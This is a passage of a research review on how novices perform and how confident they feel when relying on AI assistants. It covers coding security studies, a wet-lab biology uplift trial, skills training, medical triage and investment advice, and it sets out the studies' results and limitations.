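The best-known experiment, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), gave 47 people, most of them students, five small programming problems. Of these people, 33 could use an assistant that ran on Codex, a now very old OpenAI model for writing code, and 14 could not. Everyone could search the web. All of them could read simple code, but they didn't need to know anything about security.

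| Problem | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting a message | 21% | 43% |
| Signing a message | 3% | 21% |
| Restricting access to files | 12% | 29% |
| Adding an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Formatting a number (in the language C) | 21% | 14% |

The database problem shows how working code can be unsafe. People had to write code that adds a student's name and age to a table. If the code pastes the name straight into a database command, someone can enter a command instead of a name, and the database may carry it out. This flaw appeared in the code of 36% of the people with the assistant and 7% of the people without one.

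Yet on every problem, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Within the assistant group, those who had written secure code trusted the assistant less than those who hadn't. Most of the secure answers also differed a good deal from the assistant's output, which suggests that these people knew enough to correct it. One participant trusted the assistant because "it used library functions", but using library functions doesn't guarantee that code is secure.

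The evidence from Perry and colleagues is weaker than their paper's fame suggests. When they combined all five problems and adjusted for people's experience, the difference in security between code written with and without the assistant fell just short of statistical significance. Some of the confidence comparisons also rest on very few people. On the encryption problem, for example, people who had written insecure code rated its security at 3.5 on average with the assistant and 2.0 without it, but the 2.0 average comes from only two people.

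In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant then running on GPT-4o, with 44 professional developers, so the results apply to novices only indirectly. Each developer did one task with Copilot and a different one without AI, and could search the web for both. The easier task was to connect a program securely to a server. The harder one was to have a program count the unread messages in a person's Gmail account, with that person's permission.

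| Result | With Copilot | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easier task: program worked | 100% | 100% |
| Easier task: developer believed it was secure | 64% | 77% |
| Harder task: program worked | 91% | 45% |
| Harder task: developer believed it was secure | 77% | 64% |

Reviewers checked every program that worked or needed only small repairs, and none was fully secure. Across the two tasks, developers believed 31 of the 44 solutions they wrote with Copilot were secure, and 31 of the 44 they wrote without it. They recognised that their code was insecure less often with Copilot (3 times, compared with 8), but the difference could be due to chance. The developers were badly overconfident about security, and Copilot made little difference.

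This doesn't overturn the earlier result. If every solution fails, an assistant can't lower the pass rate, and professionals may judge code differently from students. Less experienced developers did seem to judge the security of their code less accurately, though this too could be chance. A trial with people closer to novices is still at the pilot stage. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) tested eight doctoral students with basic to intermediate Python skills, who repaired insecure programs with and without GPT-4o mini. Their repairs passed the security tests 50% of the time with the assistant and 44% without, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few people.

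Copilot could have helped the developers more. Only two of the 44 deliberately brought up security with Copilot, although all of them knew that the researchers would check for it. When Mousavi and colleagues later reopened the saved chats and asked Copilot to improve the code's security, it corrected 13 of the 14 cases in which the code allowed an outdated form of encryption. It did much worse on the harder task, where it missed several of the flaws. A novice is less likely than a professional to know to ask about security.

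*Secure Coding with AI* (2025) reports that GPT-4o detected about 56% of the security flaws in a set of programs and fixed about 53%, and that newer models, including GPT-5, did better a year later. But AI-written code that works is often still insecure. In one benchmark described in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), researchers could successfully attack about half of the AI-written programs that worked correctly. In another, most of the working solutions by coding agents were insecure, even when the request included hints about the danger. People who judge a program by whether it runs could still be as wrong about its security as Perry and colleagues' participants were.

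### How people check code they didn't write

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) surveyed scientists who program, and over half said they checked AI-written code by running it. Those with less than about four years of programming experience had more confidence in the AI than in themselves, while those with more experience had more confidence in themselves. Beginners' greater confidence in the AI may be sensible. More worryingly, the survey found no sign that people who were confident in their checks used more or different checks than people who weren't.

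People with no programming background can now make software with AI. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 people who practise "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and judging the result mainly by running it. The study concludes that AI lets more people make software without giving them the expertise to evaluate it.

Reading the code doesn't always help, even for people who can program. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and their colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a result isn't what it should be. One function listed the items that two lists have in common. A flawed assertion for it looked reasonable but rejected the correct result whenever an item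 appeared twice in the first list.

The programmers had to decide whether each assertion was correct. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the flawed ones, no better than chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Plain-language explanations didn't improve their judgement overall, and poor explanations raised their confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no explanation. The researchers chose functions with one correct and one flawed assertion, so the experiment doesn't show how often people meet such errors in practice.

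Flawed code may be much rarer with current models. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), novice software-engineering students rated 82% of AI outputs as perfect and 17% as having minor flaws, and reported major errors in only five of 962 exchanges. But these are the students' own judgements, and a student who can't spot an error will rate the output as perfect. Students were less confident in their evaluation when they had noticed a minor flaw, so people may be more confident after missing an error than after finding one.

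### Novices writing their first programs

Few experiments measure both novices' ability and their confidence in it. *Using ChatGPT with Novice Arduino Programmers* (Johnson, Doss and Estepp, 2024) reports one, a small study of 33 undergraduates in an introductory course on agricultural technology, which used ChatGPT 3.5 in the autumn of 2023. The students had to program an Arduino, a cheap circuit board that can control lights, motors and sensors, to make two lights blink in a particular order. Seventeen wrote the program themselves, and 16 had ChatGPT write it.

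The two groups' programs scored about equally well, but the ChatGPT group afterwards scored 0.76 standard deviations lower on a test of Arduino programming and 0.75 standard deviations lower on self-efficacy. Since their confidence was lower by about as much as their ability, producing a working program doesn't seem to have convinced them that they could program.

Self-efficacy scales can't show whether either group was overconfident, and with 33 students both differences are uncertain. The comparison group wrote their own programs. Struggling through a task and succeeding may build more confidence than copying code from a website, so comparing ChatGPT with web search might give a different result. A larger study of 153 school students, *The effectiveness of ChatGPT in assisting high school students*, also found lower self-efficacy among those who programmed with ChatGPT, though it did not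 randomly assign them.

Johnson later tested whether agriculture students could get ChatGPT to solve a harder problem. Science Societies reports that 9 of 11 pairs got a working program after one to six prompts. In the University of Arkansas' *Study Shows Successful Use of ChatGPT in Ag Education*, Johnson concludes that students can do this without "any deep knowledge of programming". They did need to know their equipment. One prompt that worked the first time listed which pin each part was connected to and the distances at which a sensor should switch the power on and off.

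In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) compared ChatGPT with web search, which the Arduino experiment did not do. They gave computer science students three introductory tasks in C, with either ChatGPT-4.5 or a conventional search engine, and analysed the results of 55 of them. The ChatGPT group scored 89% and the search group 53%. Two days later, the ChatGPT group recalled less of the material (39%, compared with 52%), a pattern similar to the one among programmers learning an unfamiliar library. The ChatGPT group also credited themselves with only 45% of the code they submitted, less than the search group did. They seem to have known, at least when the task was fresh, that much of the work wasn't theirs.

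## Novices learning hands-on skills with chatbots, the internet and videos

A novice can paste a chatbot's code straight into a program, but to lay a level row of bricks she has to turn the chatbot's instructions into movements. Even when the instructions are correct and clear, she can fail because she lacks the manual skill. But practical work can also expose mistakes she would miss on a screen, because cell cultures die and walls come out crooked. How overconfident people become may depend on how soon they notice such failures.

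### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest test, which Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject, so many knew some theory but almost none were used to working in a laboratory.

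The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. At first these included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available in August. The internet-only group could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, but not AI summaries. Everyone took a four-hour course on using chatbots before learning which group they were in.

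Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The trial had five tasks. The main measure was whether a person completed all three "core" tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. The table combines figures from the paper and from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

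| Task | Success with chatbots | Success with internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with chatbots and five without them completed all three core tasks, a difference too small to be meaningful. The strongest evidence of a benefit was in growing cells, where the success rate was 13.6 percentage points higher with chatbots (margin of error from 2 points lower to 28 higher). Chatbot users also succeeded about six days sooner on average and typically needed three attempts instead of four. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with chatbots and 63% without. That gap is less likely to be due to chance, but the comparison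 excludes everyone who dropped out.

Counting only finished tasks misses people who got most of the way, so Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. Chatbot users had a higher completion rate at 21 of them, all except the final step in assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A few extra people who get started can therefore put a group ahead at several steps. When the researchers modelled how far each person got, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability that chatbots helped, depending on the task.

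The trial was too small to detect a moderate benefit on its main measure. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the chatbot group to complete the core tasks, but far fewer did. As a result, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that chatbots multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. A very large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest benefit or none is still possible. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* adds that we don't yet know whether randomized controlled trials (RCTs) like this one overstate or understate AI's real-world effects.

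Given these results, chatbot users would have been right to feel somewhat more confident than the internet group about growing cells. If they had felt much more confident about completing the whole sequence, they would have been more overconfident than that group.

### When a chatbot's advice was wrong

People sent the chatbots an average of 23 messages a day. They got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. Assembling DNA was harder because the chatbots had to analyse genetic sequences and recommend materials, and they often got both wrong.

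Chatbot users asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group did, but the two groups asked for the correct materials at similar rates. Overconfidence could explain this pattern, but the chatbot users may instead have found a plan faster. They could also try again as often as they liked, so guessing early may have been sensible.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), reviewed the participants' conversations with the chatbots. They found that the chatbots frequently gave incorrect advice and that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. Incorrect advice therefore caused some of the participants' failures, and newer models might prevent these.

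### What the participants came to believe

In a survey at the trial's fifth session, both the chatbot group and the internet group rated chatbots as useful, at about 4 out of 5. Between weeks 2 and 8, chatbot users came to believe less strongly that the chatbots were helping them, while people in the internet group came to believe more strongly that chatbots would have helped them. The survey covered participants' chances of success and the time and number of attempts they would need.

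Failed attempts may have corrected the chatbot users' expectations. When their cells died or they ordered the wrong materials, they could often trace the problem to a chatbot's advice. But failure alone can't explain the change, because the internet group failed about as often and their opinion of chatbots rose. They had no bad chatbot advice to remember, so they could imagine that a chatbot would have solved their problems.

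People who came to think less of the chatbot may not have judged their own ability any more accurately. Someone might decide that the chatbot was useless and that she had become good at growing cells in spite of it. The users' new opinion of the chatbot may also have been no more accurate than their old one. The chatbots probably did help a little, so some users may have expected too much at first and later underestimated the help they got.

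People also rated their performance and effort throughout the trial on a standard workload questionnaire. Hong and colleagues describe the two groups' ratings as similar. Effort ratings were about 5.7 in both groups in the first week, and 5.1 with chatbots and 5.4 without in the last week.

Chatbot users gave their own performance higher numbers than the internet group gave theirs, in both the first week (5.8 versus 5.0) and the last (5.1 versus 4.5). Judging from the published averages, chance would not easily produce the first-week difference. But it is hard to interpret, because the questionnaire's performance scale usually runs from good to poor and the paper doesn't report whether this version did. If it did, the higher numbers mean chatbot users rated themselves worse than the internet group rated itself, but if the scale was reversed, they rated themselves better.

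A test of overconfidence would need to plot confidence against success, which the researchers didn't do. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so a plot of the main result would have shown little. The cell-growing task would have suited this test better, because 95 people succeeded and 58 did not. If the researchers had asked each person before each attempt how likely it was to work, they could have drawn a calibration curve for each group and seen whether calibration improved over the eight weeks.

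Most people who use a chatbot for a practical job don't make repeated attempts with a scientist checking each one. The woman with the light switch stops once the lamp comes on. If the trial's participants became more realistic, it may have been because they kept finding out in the laboratory that they had failed.

When asked at the end what had helped, both groups named YouTube more often than any single chatbot. This comparison puts the chatbots at a slight disadvantage, since people could choose from three companies' models and may have split their answers between them. Still, chatbot users spent more time with chatbots than with any one website, so they must have found something in the videos that they didn't get from the chatbots.

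### Experts expected too much as well

Experts also overestimated what chatbots would do in the laboratory. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict how many participants would complete the core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

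| | Internet alone | With chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Median prediction, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median prediction, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median prediction, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected chatbots to more than double the success rate. METR (2026) notes that o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, so a forecaster who took that score as a guide to what a beginner could achieve with o3 would have expected a large benefit. But experts write the questions in such tests, and they know the right terms and what to ask, while a novice may be unable to describe what has gone wrong.

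Virologists' predictions were furthest from the actual results, though this may be partly chance because there were only 17 virologists. They overestimated even how well people without chatbots would do, so trust in AI can't fully explain their error. Perhaps people who have done a procedure hundreds of times forget how hard it was at first. If so, an expert who finds a chatbot's instructions complete may misjudge whether a beginner could follow them.

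After learning the results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of people with chatbots would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These predictions are cautious given how fast the models have improved. They may be too low now that chatbots give more accurate advice, or about right if most of the difficulty is in the manual work.

### Dental students who gained both skill and confidence

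A rise in confidence can be deserved. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Application Capability of ChatGPT as an Instructor in Skills Education*, studied 187 dental students in China who had a week to learn a surgical procedure. They randomly assigned them to learn from videos alone or from videos plus ChatGPT-3.5, already an old model at the time of the study in late 2024. Students in the ChatGPT group could ask it about anything they didn't understand and check whether they had the steps right.

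At the end of the week, the students performed the procedure in a virtual-reality simulator, which scored them automatically. Those who had used ChatGPT averaged 73.1 out of 100, compared with 65.5 for those who had only videos. Because the simulator tested what students could do on their own, this result is more encouraging than the gains in fractions practice, which disappeared when people lost the assistant.

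The ChatGPT group also finished with higher self-efficacy, although the difference was only just statistically significant. The two groups had started with similar self-efficacy and similar scores on a test of theory, so confidence and skill seem to have risen together. The agriculture students who had ChatGPT write their Arduino programs ended up with less of both. One possible reason is that ChatGPT could write the programs for them, while the dental students still had to learn to perform the surgery themselves.

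Nearly all the improvement in skill came from the half of students who scored lower on a test of picturing objects rotating in space. In that half, ChatGPT users averaged 70.2 on the simulator and the others 55.4. In the higher-scoring half, the averages were 76.6 and 73.9, a difference that could be due to chance. Written explanations may have helped the lower-scoring students follow movements they couldn't work out from the video.

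Huang and colleagues compared self-efficacy between the two groups, but not by spatial ability within them. If ChatGPT raised it equally for everyone, students with good spatial ability would have gained confidence with little extra skill to justify it. The study also didn't compare each student's self-efficacy with that student's performance, so its self-efficacy scores, like those in the Arduino study, can't show whether either group was overconfident.

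The students were in the fourth or fifth year of a dental degree and had already studied the theory, so they were better placed than most beginners to notice a strange answer. One group used ChatGPT in addition to the videos, while the comparison group got nothing in its place, so some of the benefit may have come from spending more time or attention on the procedure. The experiment supports using a chatbot alongside a demonstration, but it didn't test using a chatbot instead of one.

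### Better brickwork, less confidence

A small experiment published in 2026, supported by masons at Princeton University, compared a chatbot with a video. Eight people with little or no experience of masonry each laid one row of bricks, on either a straight wall or a corner. Four could watch a video of a certified mason as often as they liked. The other four could question GPT-4o on a phone by typing, speaking or sending photographs. The mason from the video then rated each row from 1 to 7 without knowing which method its builder had used.

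| Mason's rating out of 7 | Chatbot | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Overall craftsmanship | 5.5 | 3.75 |
| Average of all the ratings | 4.71 | 3.93 |

The chatbot users did better work but ended up less confident. They felt they understood the task better than before, but their confidence that they could complete it fell slightly. Their confidence in handling unexpected situations fell sharply for three of the four, while it stayed the same or rose for nearly everyone in the video group.

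The researchers think the chatbot users started out overconfident and became more realistic. That is possible, but the users did good work, so they may have become underconfident instead. Finding out would have required giving them an unexpected problem, such as a crooked row to build on, and seeing how they coped.

The experiment can't establish that chatbots teach bricklaying better than videos, because each group had only four people and one person could change the result. The chatbot user with the highest average rating had considerable experience of other construction work. The ratings within the video group weren't independent, because one person's misplaced brick caused trouble for the person who built the next row. The experiment provides more useful evidence about why people lost confidence.

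All four chatbot users asked for pictures. One received an image that showed a tool the wrong way round, and later looked up a video to find out how to use it. Another was told that mortar should be like peanut butter, but would have preferred to see how runny good mortar is. Most stopped consulting the chatbot once they started laying bricks, when their hands were busy and typing on a phone was awkward. Only one sent it a photo of the wall to ask whether the work was right.

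Unlike the dental students, these people had no demonstration to go with the chatbot's explanations. That might be why their confidence fell while the dental students' rose, though the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. People in the video group could see what to do, but they complained that they had nobody to ask when their own wall didn't look like the one on the screen.

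### Why written steps can mislead

Much of the skill in manual work is tacit, meaning people know it by sight and feel and can't fully put it into words. A biologist can see when cells are unhealthy, and a mason can feel when mortar is too wet. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone may convey this kind of skill better than reading a chatbot's replies.

A beginner can easily understand an instruction and still not learn what she needs from it. If she reads that mortar should resemble peanut butter, the familiar comparison may make her feel she knows the right consistency. But peanut butter can be stiff or runny, and only someone who has handled good mortar knows which the writer meant. Similarly, when the woman with the light switch reads that she should tighten a screw "firmly", she turns it until it feels firm to her. If it is still too loose, the lamp may work for months before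 the connection overheats.

Instructions can also leave out details that experienced people no longer notice. The bricks in the masonry experiment had one side meant to face outwards. GPT-4o didn't mention this and the chatbot users didn't ask, so they scored lower on brick placement. People can't ask about a detail they don't know exists. A video shows the correct side facing out even if nobody mentions it, although a viewer may still miss it.

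A chatbot also depends on what the user tells it. An experienced colleague might see that someone is holding a tool badly, but a person who doesn't know that her grip is wrong won't describe it to a chatbot. Photographs can help, but 40% of the chatbot users in the laboratory trial never uploaded one. People who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so the pictures may not have shown what mattered. *Hand by Hand* (2025) points out that most training systems based on language models respond with speech or images and don't physically guide the learner's hands.

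The effect on confidence probably depends on when people discover what the instructions left out. Museum visitors rated their learning from a juggling video lower once they had held the pins, and the bricklayers seem to have had a similar experience with mortar. For such tasks, written steps may mislead people most before they begin, and people then lose confidence as they do the work. When they can't feel a mistake, as with the loose screw, they can stay confident after doing the job badly.

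A lack of tacit skill is not always the main obstacle. Growing cells depends heavily on tacit skill, since people must keep the cells free of contamination and judge their health by eye. But both groups in the laboratory trial did better at it than the researchers expected, and it was the task on which chatbots seemed to help most. Assembling DNA went badly partly because the chatbots got facts wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues likewise conclude that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Better models can correct wrong facts, but they may help less with physical judgments, such as whether a screw needs another half turn.

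Words can still convey some of what people learn by touch, if the writer knows what to include. In *Lost in Instructions*, Padma Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) watched seven blind people assemble a desk organiser and a ring light, then set up and fix a lamp timer and an alarm clock. The participants used AI tools such as ChatGPT and Be My AI, which runs on GPT-4, to read the manuals and describe the parts. Only one participant completed any task without human help, and he completed only the ring light.

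He was a former carpenter and also got three of the four steps right on the desk organiser. Others who were just as good with the AI tools did much worse at assembling it. His experience didn't help with the timer or the clock, where he got no steps right. Blind people can't glance at a diagram to check an answer, so we can't infer from these results how often sighted people would fail. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure confidence. It does show how hard it can be to act on a description of an object without knowing how its parts should fit together.

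When participants asked for help, a researcher described how each part felt, explained how to position it, and told them how to check the result. For the desk organiser, each slot should hold only one panel, and a panel that feels sloped isn't level. With instructions like these, people asked for clarification nearly 80% less often than they had with the AI tools. A similar instruction for the light switch would be to tug gently on each wire, with the power still off, to check that it doesn't move, which a beginner can do without knowing how tight "firmly" is.

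## Health and money: acting on chatbot advice

Acting on advice about health or money rarely takes manual skill. A non-expert who gets the right answer can call an ambulance or buy a share as well as an expert. But the non-expert first has to tell the chatbot the relevant facts of their case, pick out the useful part of its reply and decide whether to trust it. Researchers have mostly studied these decisions using hypothetical patients and investors, so that bad advice harms no one.

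### Medical decisions with a chatbot or a search engine

In a February 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, Bean, Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether chatbots help the public make medical decisions. The 1,298 participants, most with no medical training, read detailed descriptions of patients. They then said what they thought was wrong and what the patient should do, from treating the problem at home to calling an ambulance.

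According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use any other method they liked. Most people without a chatbot used a search engine.

When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named the right condition 95% of the time. People using the same models named it less than 35% of the time, and people using their own methods named it more than 40% of the time. Mahdi told Science News that this difference was statistically meaningful.

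The models were much weaker at deciding what to do. By themselves they recommended the right action about 56% of the time, so even people who described every symptom and followed every reply would have chosen wrongly in more than four cases out of ten. People using the models chose the right action about 44% of the time, no better than the control group, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report.

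Neither news report mentions a measure of how confident people were. If chatbot users were as confident as the control group, they were more overconfident about the diagnosis by at least 5 points and about equally overconfident about what to do. But the chatbot's medical advice might have raised their confidence, as GPT-4's event-planning advice raised people's confidence in themselves.

### Where the conversations went wrong

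About half of the mistakes seemed to start with the user. The Star describes someone who told a chatbot about "severe stomach pains" lasting an hour, but left out details such as where the pain was and how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, but the right answer was gallstones, which the missing details would probably have indicated.

Two other people read the same description of a patient with bleeding around the brain. One told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light, and got the answer that it might be a migraine or tension headache, with advice to rest in a dark room. The other described a sudden headache, the worst ever, and got advice to seek emergency care.

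Bean said that "very, very small words make very big differences". In this case, though, the second message also said that the headache had come on suddenly, which the first did not, and GPT-4o's reply mentioned this as a sign of danger. A doctor who heard the first message would probably have asked how the headache began, but a layperson may not know that this matters. Similarly, the novice bricklayers didn't know to ask which side of a brick should face outwards.

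*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the gap between a patient's vague worry and a problem a doctor can work with the "preformulation gap". Doctors usually close it by asking questions. The paper cites a 1975 study in which doctors diagnosed 80 new patients after only reading the referral letter and taking a history. In 66 cases, the initial diagnosis matched the one they finally accepted.

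Missing details can lead a model to give wrong answers even when no patient is involved. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a test in which Zada and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4.0 incomplete questions like those people ask when diagnosing themselves. Experts and non-experts both accepted only 31% of its 94 answers as correct.

Some of the Oxford participants also ignored a correct diagnosis from the chatbot. This kind of under-reliance also lowered novices' scores on the biology questions.

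A full description doesn't guarantee that the advice will help, either. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 600 people in Germany a description by a real patient who was deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and self-care. They then read advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, an app for assessing symptoms, and chose again.

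| Source of advice | Right choice before advice | Right choice after advice |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Ada | 53.2% | 64.5% |

The experiment took place in March 2024. The researchers gave ChatGPT the whole description, so missing details can't explain why its advice made no difference. The improvement with Ada shows that people were willing to change their minds. ChatGPT's advice may have been wrong too often, or people may have found it hard to use. In separate interviews with 24 people who used one of the two systems, some said the amount of information overwhelmed them. People in the main experiment saw only a saved reply, so they couldn't ask ChatGPT to explain or shorten it.

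### Telling good medical answers from bad ones

A chatbot's errors would matter less if laypeople could recognise bad medical advice. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether they can, using real questions from a website where doctors answer the public. GPT-3, now a very old model, wrote its own answers to 150 questions. Four doctors rated 56% of these answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low.

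In one experiment, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing who had written them. They imagined being the patient, said whether each answer was valid, and rated its other qualities from 1 to 5.

| Rating | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
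| Would seek medical care | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.42 |

People trusted GPT-3's accurate answers more than the doctors' answers, and its inaccurate ones about as much as the doctors'. When they imagined acting on the advice, they were about as willing to follow a poor answer as a good one, and the small differences could have been due to chance.

In another experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, but rated their confidence at nearly 4 out of 5. They were about as confident in their wrong guesses as in their right ones.

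These results probably make laypeople look worse than they are. An answer counted as "low accuracy" if most of the doctors said "maybe" or "no" when asked whether it was accurate, so some of these answers may have been largely right. The doctors also knew that an AI had written them. Shekar and colleagues asked six other doctors to compare GPT-3's answers with the human doctors' answers without telling them which was which, and found no reliable difference in accuracy. Doctors who knew the source rated GPT-3's answers lower.

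The human answers were also short posts on a website, and some were badly written. One, about taping fingers for American football, had several misspellings and an unclosed bracket. Participants found GPT-3's answers easier to understand, and may have trusted them for that reason. A doctor talking to a patient might have done better than these posts.

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found that people could often spot bad advice. In August 2025, 115 people, mostly from Germany, Britain and Switzerland, judged 15 short AI-written exchanges about common health problems. Between 62% and 87% of people agreed that the advice was accurate for the ten accurate answers, compared with between 11% and 36% for the five inaccurate ones.

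People were best at spotting inaccurate advice about heartburn and worst with advice about a headache with disturbed vision, perhaps because they know more about heartburn. Trust was also about two points lower on a seven-point scale when the advice was inaccurate, but a confident or tentative tone made little difference. The result for tone conflicts with Steyvers and colleagues' finding that "I am sure" made answers more convincing. But Denecke and Gabarron didn't vary tone separately from accuracy, and people tended to think the chatbot sounded confident however it phrased its advice.

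Denecke and Gabarron decided which answers were accurate without asking a clinician, and an AI had written the inaccurate ones to be wrong on purpose. A chatbot's real mistakes may be harder to notice than deliberate ones. Still, it would be wrong to conclude from the GPT-3 study that laypeople accept any medical advice that reads well.

### Tests of newer models

The Oxford experiment used models from late 2024. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the version in the study. This is the company's own figure, but more questions should help bring out details that people forget to mention.

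Tests of advice from 2026 models have had mixed results. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 descriptions of patients and sent it 16 versions of each. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

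This figure rests on only four descriptions, two of a severe asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke, ChatGPT Health never advised less urgent care than was needed.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 descriptions to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the four emergencies, the models recommended too little urgency 17% of the time when they had to choose one of four letters, as in the original test, and 50% of the time when they answered a patient's message in their own words.

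All of the answers counted as errors told the patient to be seen the same day, which the scoring treated as "within 24 to 48 hours", so the 50% doesn't mean that half the answers were dangerous. Of the answers in ordinary prose, 60% made more urgent care depend on something the patient should check or report. That may be sensible in a conversation, but it leaves part of the judgement to the patient. For example, someone told to go to hospital if her breathing gets worse has to decide what counts as worse.

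Other tests found lower error rates. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. In the high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency 8% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots recommended too little urgency in 5.5% to 6.7% of psychiatric emergencies, depending on the analysis.

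No members of the public used the chatbots in these tests, so the tests can't show whether people now make better decisions with a chatbot than with a search engine. A chatbot's high score without users is a poor guide to this, because the 2024 models already named 95% of the conditions by themselves. Finding out would require repeating the Oxford experiment with current models and, this time, asking participants about their confidence.

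### Choosing investments

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can tell when financial advice doesn't suit them. In late 2024, 60 people with an interest in investing each played an investor described in a short story, such as a cautious one who wanted regular dividends. A chatbot adviser based on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model even then, asked about their preferences. The participants then discussed four companies with it, one at a time, and ranked them by how much they wanted to invest in each.

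The researchers compared these rankings with an expert's ranking for the same investor. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. In the first study, 29 people tried both an adviser without information about their preferences and one with it.

| Adviser | Correlation with expert's ranking |
|---|---|
| No information about preferences | 0.11 |
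| Personalised, everyone | 0.31 |
| Personalised, more than half of preferences understood | 0.48 |
| Personalised, half or fewer understood | −0.23 |

The adviser helped people when it had correctly identified their preferences, but when it hadn't, they tended to prefer the less suitable companies. The negative result is uncertain because, judging from the averages, it comes from only about a quarter of the 29 people.

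Both the users and the chatbot caused misunderstandings. Some people confused growth stocks with value stocks, shares that look cheap for what the company is worth. The chatbot sometimes recorded a preference that contradicted what the person had said, especially if they had sounded unsure. As in the medical conversations, people who knew little about the subject gave poor descriptions, and the chatbot didn't always detect this.

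People didn't seem to notice which adviser had more information about them. On a seven-point scale, they rated the adviser with no information 5.76 for understanding their needs and the personalised one 5.72. They rated both 5.69 for knowledge of the stocks.

In a second study, people were more willing to use an outgoing adviser than a careful, reserved one (5.46 compared with 4.89). Their rankings matched the expert's less closely after talking to the outgoing one (0.12 compared with 0.26), although with 31 people that difference could be due to chance.

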